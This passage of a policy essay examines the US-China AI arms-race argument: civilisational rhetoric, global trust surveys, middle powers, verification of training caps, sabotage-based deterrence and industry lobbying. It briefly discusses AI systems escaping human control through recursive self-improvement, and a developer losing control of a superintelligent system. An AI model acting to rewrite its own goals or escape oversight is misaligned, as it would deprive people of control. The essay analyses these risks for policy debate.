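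The quotations from the commission are not very strong evidence for this. A "values competition" can refer to what the Chinese government does, and one can object to that without believing in clashing civilisations. Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning, provided better evidence in April 2019. She called the rivalry with China "a fight with a really different civilization" and said that the United States had never before had a great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian", although Japan had been one. Skinner was talking about the rivalry in general, not about AI, but her job was to plan American foreign policy.

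Even so, explaining why people might find the arms-race argument persuasive, as McInerney does, doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Americans said much the same about the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, when they feared a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist, so the argument doesn't depend on racial prejudice. But prejudice could make people too confident where the evidence is thin. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows exactly what it wants from AI, and people can easily fall back on the stereotype of a patient, secretive and united rival.

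McInerney says she does not aim to defend the Chinese state's AI policies "in any way", and mentions its violent persecution of Uyghurs. She treats anti-Chinese rhetoric as only one example of AI nationalism and invites others to study the rest, which leaves open how far her account applies elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* notes that AI nationalism is rising around the world, though talk of the race still centres on the United States and China.

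### China is not one mind

Whittaker and her co-authors complain that writers often treat China as a monolith, with an all-powerful state on one side and the "democratic West" on the other. They mention Chinese gig workers who have spoken out about their conditions and a lively public debate about facial recognition. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had begun requiring visitors to scan their faces, and a court ordered it to pay him and delete his data. A year earlier, Robin Li of Baidu had infuriated many Chinese internet users by saying that Chinese people were willing to trade privacy for convenience.

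The government is not entirely unified either. Local officials built data centres that the central government didn't want, and the heads of Chinese AI companies disagree about whether AGI is near. But a professor can challenge a business such as a wildlife park in court more safely than he can challenge the Politburo. A few top leaders would probably decide what to do with a superintelligence, and the debate about facial recognition would not bind them. So the assumption of unity is wrong about Chinese society but less wrong about who would control the most powerful system.

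Whittaker and colleagues want people to hold both governments to account rather than argue about whose abuses are "worse", which they think ends in "whataboutery". This is sensible advice for someone who wants to stop the abuses, but it is less helpful for deciding whether an American or a Chinese victory would be better, because that requires a comparison.

Confusing a government with a people also harms the country that does it. In 2018 the US Justice Department began its China Initiative against economic espionage. Prosecutors pursued a number of scientists of Chinese descent, some over paperwork about foreign funding, and later dropped several of the cases. The department ended the programme in 2022, partly because it had created a perception of bias. Wong says top researchers are increasingly moving to China amid such scrutiny. Losing them works against a country trying to win an AI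 race.

### Rights without a Western owner

Someone who wants the United States to win can accept much of this criticism and reply that people can oppose a one-party state without being hostile to those who live under it. Many who live under it oppose it too. In 2008 more than 300 Chinese citizens signed Charter 08, which called for free elections, independent courts and universal human rights. The authorities sentenced Liu Xiaobo, one of its main authors, to 11 years in prison. In 2014 they gave a life sentence to Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist who had asked the government to respect its own laws on minority autonomy. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters sawed down "smart lampposts" because they feared the posts would be used to watch them, though the city government denied that the posts could recognise faces.

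Taiwan is probably the best counterexample to the idea that democracy belongs to one civilisation. Its people have elected their president directly since 1996, and most speak Chinese and have Chinese ancestors. They also have more reason than almost anyone to worry about a Chinese lead in AI. Dismissing that worry as mere anti-Asian prejudice would mean ignoring what many Taiwanese say.

People from outside the West also helped to define human rights. The Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang helped to draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and argued for leaving out references to God and nature so that people of any tradition could accept it. Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings", and Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile pushed for economic and social rights. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote on the Declaration. In 1981 African states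 adopted their own charter, which kept most of the familiar rights and added duties and the rights of peoples.

In the 1990s some Asian leaders claimed that "Asian values" favoured order over liberty. Kim Dae-jung, a former political prisoner who later became president of South Korea, replied that Asia had democratic traditions of its own. The Indian economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument and added that authoritarian governments are poor guides to what their people value.

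These replies save part of the values premise but change what it supports. Stated in universal terms, the premise is that great power is safer with a government that voters can remove and courts can overrule. This version doesn't assume that Western leadership is normal or that everyone shares American values, and it still counts heavily against the Communist Party. But the same standard applies to an American president who tries to escape the courts, and to the Gulf monarchies now hosting American AI. It also doesn't single out the United States, because Taiwan, South Korea or a group of democracies would meet it equally well, or perhaps better. It is a good reason to try to stop a one-party state from dominating the world, but a weaker reason to want any single country to dominate it.

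### Whom other countries trust

In early 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. It did not survey people in China. The table gives the percentage of respondents who had "a lot of" or "some" trust.

| Country | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
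| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| Median of all 25 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

The medians give the arms-race argument some support, since more people trust the United States than China. The United States was more trusted in 17 of the 24 other countries, although the difference was too small to mean much in several of them, including Kenya and Brazil. China was more trusted in six, and the two were tied in Nigeria. Majorities in most of the European countries had little or no trust in China, and only 7 percent of Japanese people trusted it. These results suggest that distrust of the Chinese government is not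 only a Western prejudice.

But the survey's results don't fit the picture of two sides well. In the median country, less than half of the public trusted the United States, and more people trusted the EU than either great power. Nine of the countries are EU members, which raises the EU's figure, but the median elsewhere was still 48 percent. Nigerians trusted the United States and China equally, and both far more than their own government. In 19 countries, young people trusted China more than older people did. In Spain, 54 percent of adults under 35 trusted it, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over.

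These answers probably reflect people's views of countries more than their views of AI. According to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, people who like a country tend to trust it as a regulator, and only 12 percent of Kenyans and 14 percent of Indians had heard a lot about AI. Pew also asked about regulation, not about who should have a superintelligence. Someone might trust the EU to write rules for chatbots and still want the United States to have the strongest military AI.

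The results suggest that the value gap varies widely from place to place. A Kenyan who doesn't care whether the United States or China wins still shares the extra danger of racing, so any race leaves her worse off.

A Taiwanese voter might put the value gap at 0.8. In the earlier illustration, the outcome would then be worth 0.71 to her if the United States raced alone and 0.57 if both countries held back, so she would want the United States to race. If China raced in response, the value would fall to 0.51, and she too would have been better off with mutual restraint. "The rest of the world" therefore has no single interest in the outcome.

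### Bargaining with both sides

Governments outside the two great powers mostly try to benefit from both. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls the more capable of them "technological swing states" and uses South Korea, Singapore and India as examples. They can delay commitments until it is clearer whose technology will win, align with one side on some matters but not others, or mediate disputes about standards. Tran argues that these states benefit from AI systems being hard to inspect, because if the United States and China can't verify each other's claims, a country that both trust could certify and audit systems for them.

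Singapore offers an example of hedging. Its government funds SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia, whose developers have built versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Latin American institutions led by Chile's National Center for AI have worked together on Latam-GPT, a model trained on material from the region. Developers can thus use further training to give a foreign model some local knowledge and values fairly cheaply. They can't easily build a frontier model of their own, so they depend on somebody else continuing to publish or sell one.

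AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) explains how that dependence could become a problem. If both great powers sold AI much as exporters sell oil, a middle power could deal with both as long as it had something to sell in return. If both restricted their best systems for military reasons, it would have to choose one as its patron and prove that it could protect secrets. The hardest case would be if the United States restricted its models while China offered slightly weaker ones cheaply to everybody. A country that chose the Chinese models might find later that its security depended on the American ones. Poor countries would have the least bargaining power in any of these cases.

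The assumption that countries must choose a side is mostly false today, but the arms-race argument could help make it true. A government that expects AI to determine who dominates the world has more reason to restrict access to its models and demand loyalty from other countries.

### China's offer to the rest of the world

China has built a diplomatic campaign around the countries that the two-sided picture leaves out. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twelve of the members are Asian and ten are African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. China had proposed the organization a year earlier, but no country formally announced that it would join before the signing,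 according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

The next day Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also promised to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and called for keeping AI under human control. Without naming the United States, he objected to stretching the idea of national security and to putting one country's security above that of others. The offer is modest, at fewer than 40 places for each of the roughly 130 developing countries in the UN's Group of 77. But it was addressed to those countries, while the American plan opened with a sentence about "global dominance".

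Joining WAICO doesn't necessarily mean joining a Chinese bloc. Brazil and Indonesia both trade heavily with the United States and have long resisted choosing between great powers. India stayed out, although many of its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies joined. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments as possible reasons. It also warns that India's wish to stay independent could leave it with little influence over the rules. India had sought influence another way in February 2026, when it hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi. The summit's themes of people, planet and progress were broader than the catastrophic risks that dominated the first summit, held in Britain in 2023.

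Many countries would rather discuss AI at the United Nations, where each of them has a vote. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one proposed by the United States and one by China, and each country co-sponsored the other's. A year later the Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on governing AI that is open to every member. But in September 2025 the Trump administration's representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected centralised control of AI by international organisations.

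António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing in Shanghai and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted him in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The headline credits all of humanity with an agreement among 29 of the UN's 193 members, although those 29 have over a quarter of the world's people. Xinhua was doing the same thing as the Americans who present their own values as everyone's.

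Chinese officials also talk about civilisations. In his Global Civilization Initiative of 2023, Xi asks countries to respect the diversity of civilisations and not to impose their own values on others. This tolerant-sounding message may appeal to people whom Western governments have lectured or colonised, but it treats the Chinese government as the voice of a civilisation, so that a foreigner who criticises the party seems to be insulting Chinese culture. In 2013 the party warned officials in an internal directive, Document No. 9, against "universal values" as a cover for Western ideas.

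Huntington, too, thought that human rights and liberalism were Western ideas with little resonance in most other cultures. American officials who describe the rivalry as a clash of civilisations therefore agree with Document No. 9 that these ideas are Western. That view helps the party and is unfair to people like Liu Xiaobo and Ilham Tohti, who argued for human rights within China.

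## Whether the rivals could slow down together

Governments that disagree about human rights can still agree to limit a weapon, as the United States and the Soviet Union did several times during the Cold War. Premise 5 is that the United States and China could not do the same for AI, because China would refuse an agreement or cheat on it, or because nobody could check compliance.

### What an agreement would need

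Negotiators would have to define a limit. They could cap the computing power used to train any one model, ban systems above some level of ability, or make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was complying, a planned response to cheating, and a reason to prefer the agreement to a race.

How reliable verification must be depends on which game the two sides are playing. In a trust dilemma, each side mainly needs assurance that the other is holding back, and even patchy inspections may provide enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by cheating on a partner that complied, so the agreement needs enforcement that makes cheating unprofitable.

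In the earlier illustration, a side with a value gap of 0.5 gets 0.765 from cheating successfully and 0.7125 from keeping the agreement. If the other side notices at once and races too, the cheater gets only 0.6375. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the agreement when the chance of detection is above about 41 percent. With a value gap of 0.8, that threshold rises to about 71 percent. The threshold depends on the potential cheater's value gap, so the more Chinese leaders dread an American victory, the better the inspections of China have to be. Late detection deters cheating much less, because the cheater keeps its head start.

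### What inspectors could see

Chips are the easiest thing to count, because few factories can make the best ones. Suppose an agreement limited each training run to 10²⁶ operations, the size above which a 2023 Biden order required companies to report their runs. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. Reaching the limit in that time would take about 29,000 chips. A count that missed 3 percent of the million or so AI chips that China added in 2024 could therefore miss enough for a forbidden run, though the missed chips would fall somewhat short if they were weaker than the H100.

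Counting chips also doesn't show who is using them. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November 2026. The more of its own chips China makes, the less inspectors can learn from foreign suppliers' sales records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy from Nvidia because they were trying to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

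Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines, and inspectors on site can count the chips and measure their electricity use. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Training by trial and error, which produced reasoning models, requires a model to generate vast numbers of answers, and from outside this looks much like serving customers.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers were obeying limits on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a copy of part of the model they were training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the training run. The inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to see whether the saved copies matched the record. This could reveal a forbidden run, but only on chips the inspectors knew about.

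Outside evaluators working in a laboratory could see more. They could read plans, talk to engineers and check whether a company was using a new model for research before it was allowed to. But they could not see into a secret military laboratory, and China and the United States would each suspect the other's evaluators of spying. Evaluators might also not know what to look for. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, warned that the companies themselves may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

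Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls in an arms-control "dead zone" because military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so checking a country's military AI means looking into its military and economic secrets. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need special facilities that outsiders can observe. Instead of a universal treaty, they propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

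This could make it easier to limit AI weapons, but it would do much less about superintelligence, because a company could develop a superintelligent system for civilian use, label it correctly and still lose control of it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of attack might restrain both sides if neither trusts inspections. Schmidt and Wang had both pressed the US government to move faster on military AI, so neither is an obvious opponent of racing.

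Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with hidden cyberattacks that spoiled training runs and, if these failed, move on to open attacks on power plants or data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither would expect to gain from trying to dominate. The three think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

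One objection is that sabotage is hard to time. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds. A dangerous burst of self-improvement could happen without any visible change to the data centre. A government might therefore act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over an ordinary AI system if it acted on suspicion.

Sabotage might also achieve little, because a developer can restore a model from a backup and carry on elsewhere. A state that expected attacks would hide its data centres and protect them better. Karl Mueller, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists such protection as one way to avert attacks, alongside threatening retaliation and offering rewards for restraint. But better protection would weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on. Mueller adds that a victim may not know who carried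 out a covert attack. It might not even know that it had been attacked, and then it would not learn to stop.

Supporters can reply that governments might resort to sabotage anyway, so they should discuss the limits beforehand. That seems right. But American companies already openly use AI to build better AI, and no state is publicly known to have attacked their training runs. The threat of sabotage doesn't seem to be slowing anyone down so far.

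### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that the leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The essay is quoted in *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), a critical article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Amodei called for labs to host independent evaluators, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for the other labs. Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

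Amodei's "entente" strategy of 2024 relied on democracies outpacing their authoritarian rivals. In 2026 he treated the speed of AI development as a danger and included global cooperation among the remedies. The plan would therefore eventually need China's help, while still aiming to stay ahead of it.

Chinese commentators mainly noticed the second part. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted experts who said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't shared the aim of containing China. Global Times has an interest in presenting the debate this way, but the suspicion isn't absurd. An agreement that froze everyone's position would keep the United States ahead, so China would want something in return.

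The American government did not want to slow down either. On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. After meeting Xi Jinping later that month, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He had just agreed to talks with China, but these were about managing risks while the competition continued.

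### What came of the talks with China

The American and Chinese governments decided in May to hold new talks on AI safety. Their officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first of the new talks took place in September, as part of the countries' trade negotiations. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange was due by November in the American text, rather than in November as in the Chinese text.

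Bessent, who led the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and keep humans in control of the technology. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued its new chip restrictions, which China opposed.

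After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI must never launch a major military operation without human involvement. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says only that AI should always remain under human control. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz) points out that it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or just the whole operation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

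It is also unclear whether the promised exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but by early December there was apparently no public report that it had happened. Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, said that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

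The two governments can talk about AI, but they have not tried to negotiate a slowdown, so their talks can't show that one is impossible. Even modest talks may be useful, though. Former American officials told Chow that such talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

### A speed limit and a Chinese answer

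On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he still considered a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but he wanted Congress to limit its speed. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, while researchers studied the new model. The rule is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.

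He also proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train frontier models or use them internally, outside testing and audits, access for independent evaluators, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Authorities could stop training or deployment if a company fell short. Such a law may have a better chance after January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House might still resist it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

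Without waiting for a law, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also began testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, which exempts safety research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than a year. Altman has also said that slowing down brought a real competitive disadvantage.

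A few days later, at a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese experts rejected the idea of a slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who serves on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese AI strategy institute, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

This is evidence for the claim that China would refuse, but the two sides are closer on some details. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, and such systems are a large part of what Amodei fears from self-improvement. Gong called for mandatory incident reporting and wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident. An agreement on any of these is much easier to imagine than one on the overall pace of AI, but Gao and Gong were not speaking for Xi.

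### Better algorithms and broken treaties

Sceptics argue, with good reason, that any cap on computing power would weaken with time. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance by roughly two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 100-day training run that reached the same performance would need fewer chips each year and become much easier to hide.

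| Years after the agreement | Chips needed | Electricity, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 9,700 | 14 megawatts |
| 2 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts |

Negotiators could lower the cap each year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller data centres, and ordinary businesses would begin to exceed the limit. One reply is that researchers need a lot of computing power to discover better methods, so a cap on total use might slow this progress too. The agreement also doesn't have to last for ever, since two extra years of alignment research could be worth having even if inspections became unworkable in the third year.

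The history of arms control gives sceptics some support. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great naval powers limited their battleships, which are among the easiest weapons to count. They competed in building cruisers instead, and Japan later abandoned the treaty. A cap on AI training could similarly push developers towards methods it didn't cover. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while building a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

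That case is especially worrying because laboratories, like data centres, have many innocent uses. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, because it didn't need them to deter an attack, so Soviet cheating didn't leave it defenceless. Cheating on an AI agreement could do far more harm if superintelligence brought a decisive strategic advantage, which makes this precedent worse for such an agreement than it first appears.

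Other treaties worked because negotiators chose limits they could check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles, almost 2,700 in all, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty lasted three decades before it collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it. Inspectors at chip factories could do a similar job.

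China might not accept this. In 2024 it suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. But inspectors wouldn't have to find every chip. Defectors, intercepted messages or unexplained purchases could also expose a state that cheats, so a 41 percent chance of early detection might be achievable. The 71 percent needed for a side with a value gap of 0.8 would be much harder to reach, especially after algorithms have improved for a few years.

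The claim that nobody could check whether rivals were keeping to an agreement is therefore too strong for large training runs in the near future, but about right for software research in a secret laboratory. Rendall and colleagues add that existing ways of assessing AI abilities are imprecise and often wrong, so even honest governments might disagree about whether someone had broken the rules.

### Steps that need no agreement

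A government can reduce many of the risks on its own. It can make companies protect their models from theft, test new systems before using them internally, report serious incidents and let in outside evaluators. It can strengthen the computer systems of hospitals and power companies, and keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi agreed to do in 2024. It can also watch for signs that China is concentrating its chips, and pay for research on better ways to verify an agreement, so that one is possible if both sides later want it.

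Even someone who accepts all five premises of the arms-race argument should want most of these steps. Protection from theft makes a lead last longer, and an accident at an American lab could end that lead. A nuclear launch system that a cyberattack can fool is dangerous to its owner whatever China does. Tests and audits take some time, but a few weeks matter little when Chinese models are several months behind.

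A mandatory waiting period is a harder case. Suppose American companies finish two major models a year and can make no progress on the next one while they wait. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would take up four to six months of every year. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in 14 to 21 months. This is close to a worst case, because the Americans could keep working with older models, and Chinese labs that learn from American releases would slow down somewhat too. Still, if only one side had a permanent waiting period, it could eventually lose its lead.

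The arms-race argument has some force against long, unconditional delays, but a government could attach conditions to a delay. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and asked the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty. An American president could likewise support a waiting period, invite China to adopt one, and shorten the American wait if Chinese labs came within, say, three months of catching up.

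## Who uses the argument and what it does to policy

If an American president announced such a delay, critics would soon say it was letting China win. Such warnings can change government policy even if they are false. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) therefore distinguish the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. A real race gives developers a reason to skip safety work and makes conflict more likely. The narrative alone can cause some of the same harm, because a company that wrongly believes a rival is close behind will hurry as much as one that is right. The narrative might also start a real race.

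In *Mainframes*, researchers at Georgetown's CSET measured how often articles described AI as a competition between governments or companies, using phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, the American defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They also noted whether the writer or speaker used this language to explain the world, to call for change or to criticise the idea itself.

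The number of articles with race language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the language as an explanation. The Americans who most often used it to call for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. So race talk had not taken over coverage of AI by 2019, at least in these three outlets. But the study stops three years before ChatGPT, and it measures how often people talked about a race, not whether anyone acted on it.

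### Who made the argument, and for what

"When the Chips are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces who promoted the argument from 2017 to 2025 and what they wanted. An article in Transformer by one of the four is largely based on the paper. According to the paper, technology companies first used the argument to resist regulation, while defence contractors used it to ask for more military spending. Biden's officials then used it to justify limits on chip sales, and Trump's officials used it to justify removing safety rules. The table gives examples.

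| Who | What the argument was meant to support | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition | Fewer rules for Facebook |
| Alex Karp of Palantir | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | Faster military use of AI | Contracts, including one for $249 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of a California safety bill | Returns on its AI investments |
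| American Edge Project, funded by Meta, 2025 | No "patchwork" of state laws | Fewer rules for Meta |
| Nvidia | Looser export controls | Chip sales |
| Anthropic | Tighter export controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |

The last column shows what each speaker had to gain, which may not be why they spoke. The AI Now Institute describes others using the argument to oppose antitrust and privacy laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

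Companies also had many chances to make their case in person. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and some alternatives to the rules they favoured were dismissed as infeasible or even anti-American.

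The people behind Biden's chip controls may have been wrong about China, but corporate self-interest explains their actions less well, since most of them had no chips or software to sell. Several had worked at CSET or for the National Security Commission on AI, and one, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. CSET and RAND both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a worry about China in particular.

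Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had also given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the foundation is its main funder too, so it has paid for some of the work that spread the argument and some that criticises it.

### A bill, a wish list and a phone call

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks before release. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

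It is hard to say how much the warning about China mattered. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and might give people a false sense of security. Companies and politicians who were worried about California's economy also pressured him. A year later he signed a lighter safety law, although opponents could still have said it would help China.

OpenAI used the argument more broadly in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". According to Transformer, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. OpenAI cited this rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let companies train models on copyrighted works. It also wanted relief from state laws, and offered a voluntary partnership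 with the federal government in return.

Some of these requests follow from the rivalry. If Chinese companies can train on any book they like and American ones can't, the Americans have less data. But OpenAI would have wanted cheaper data and fewer state laws even if China had no AI industry. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman had already warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch".

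The White House's plan that July included much of what OpenAI had asked for, such as faster construction and pressure on states not to regulate. But Trump had revoked Biden's safety order in January, before the company wrote to him, so the overlap doesn't show that OpenAI persuaded anyone. The argument did not always work. In May 2025 the House voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said the country would lose to China without the ban. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

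Rivalry can also be a reason for more oversight, as Abiri's quotations from other companies' submissions show. Anthropic, for example, asked the government to develop "robust capabilities" to assess powerful AI systems quickly, partly because China was building such systems too.

The clearest case of the argument changing a decision came on 21 May 2026, when the White House called off President Trump's signing of an executive order about three hours before the ceremony. Under the order, companies could have voluntarily let security agencies test their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump explained that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

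David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, had called Trump that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he raised the industry's concern that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also pushed for a delay, according to a Semafor report cited in The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026). Less than two years earlier, Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, a much stricter measure.

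Frazier and Rozenshtein think the order was worth signing, but they take the objections seriously. Ninety days is a long time in this industry, and the government might not have enough staff for the reviews, since companies had recently released six models in three months. A later president could also make the reviews mandatory. The draft explicitly ruled out using it to create a licensing system, but that wouldn't bind a future president.

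The reviews probably posed little danger to the American lead. They concerned public release, so a company could presumably have kept using its new model for research during the review. It would have lost sales, which matters for the race over market share but much less for the race to superintelligence. Trump's remark also may not have given his whole reason, since one source told reporters that he "just hates regulation".

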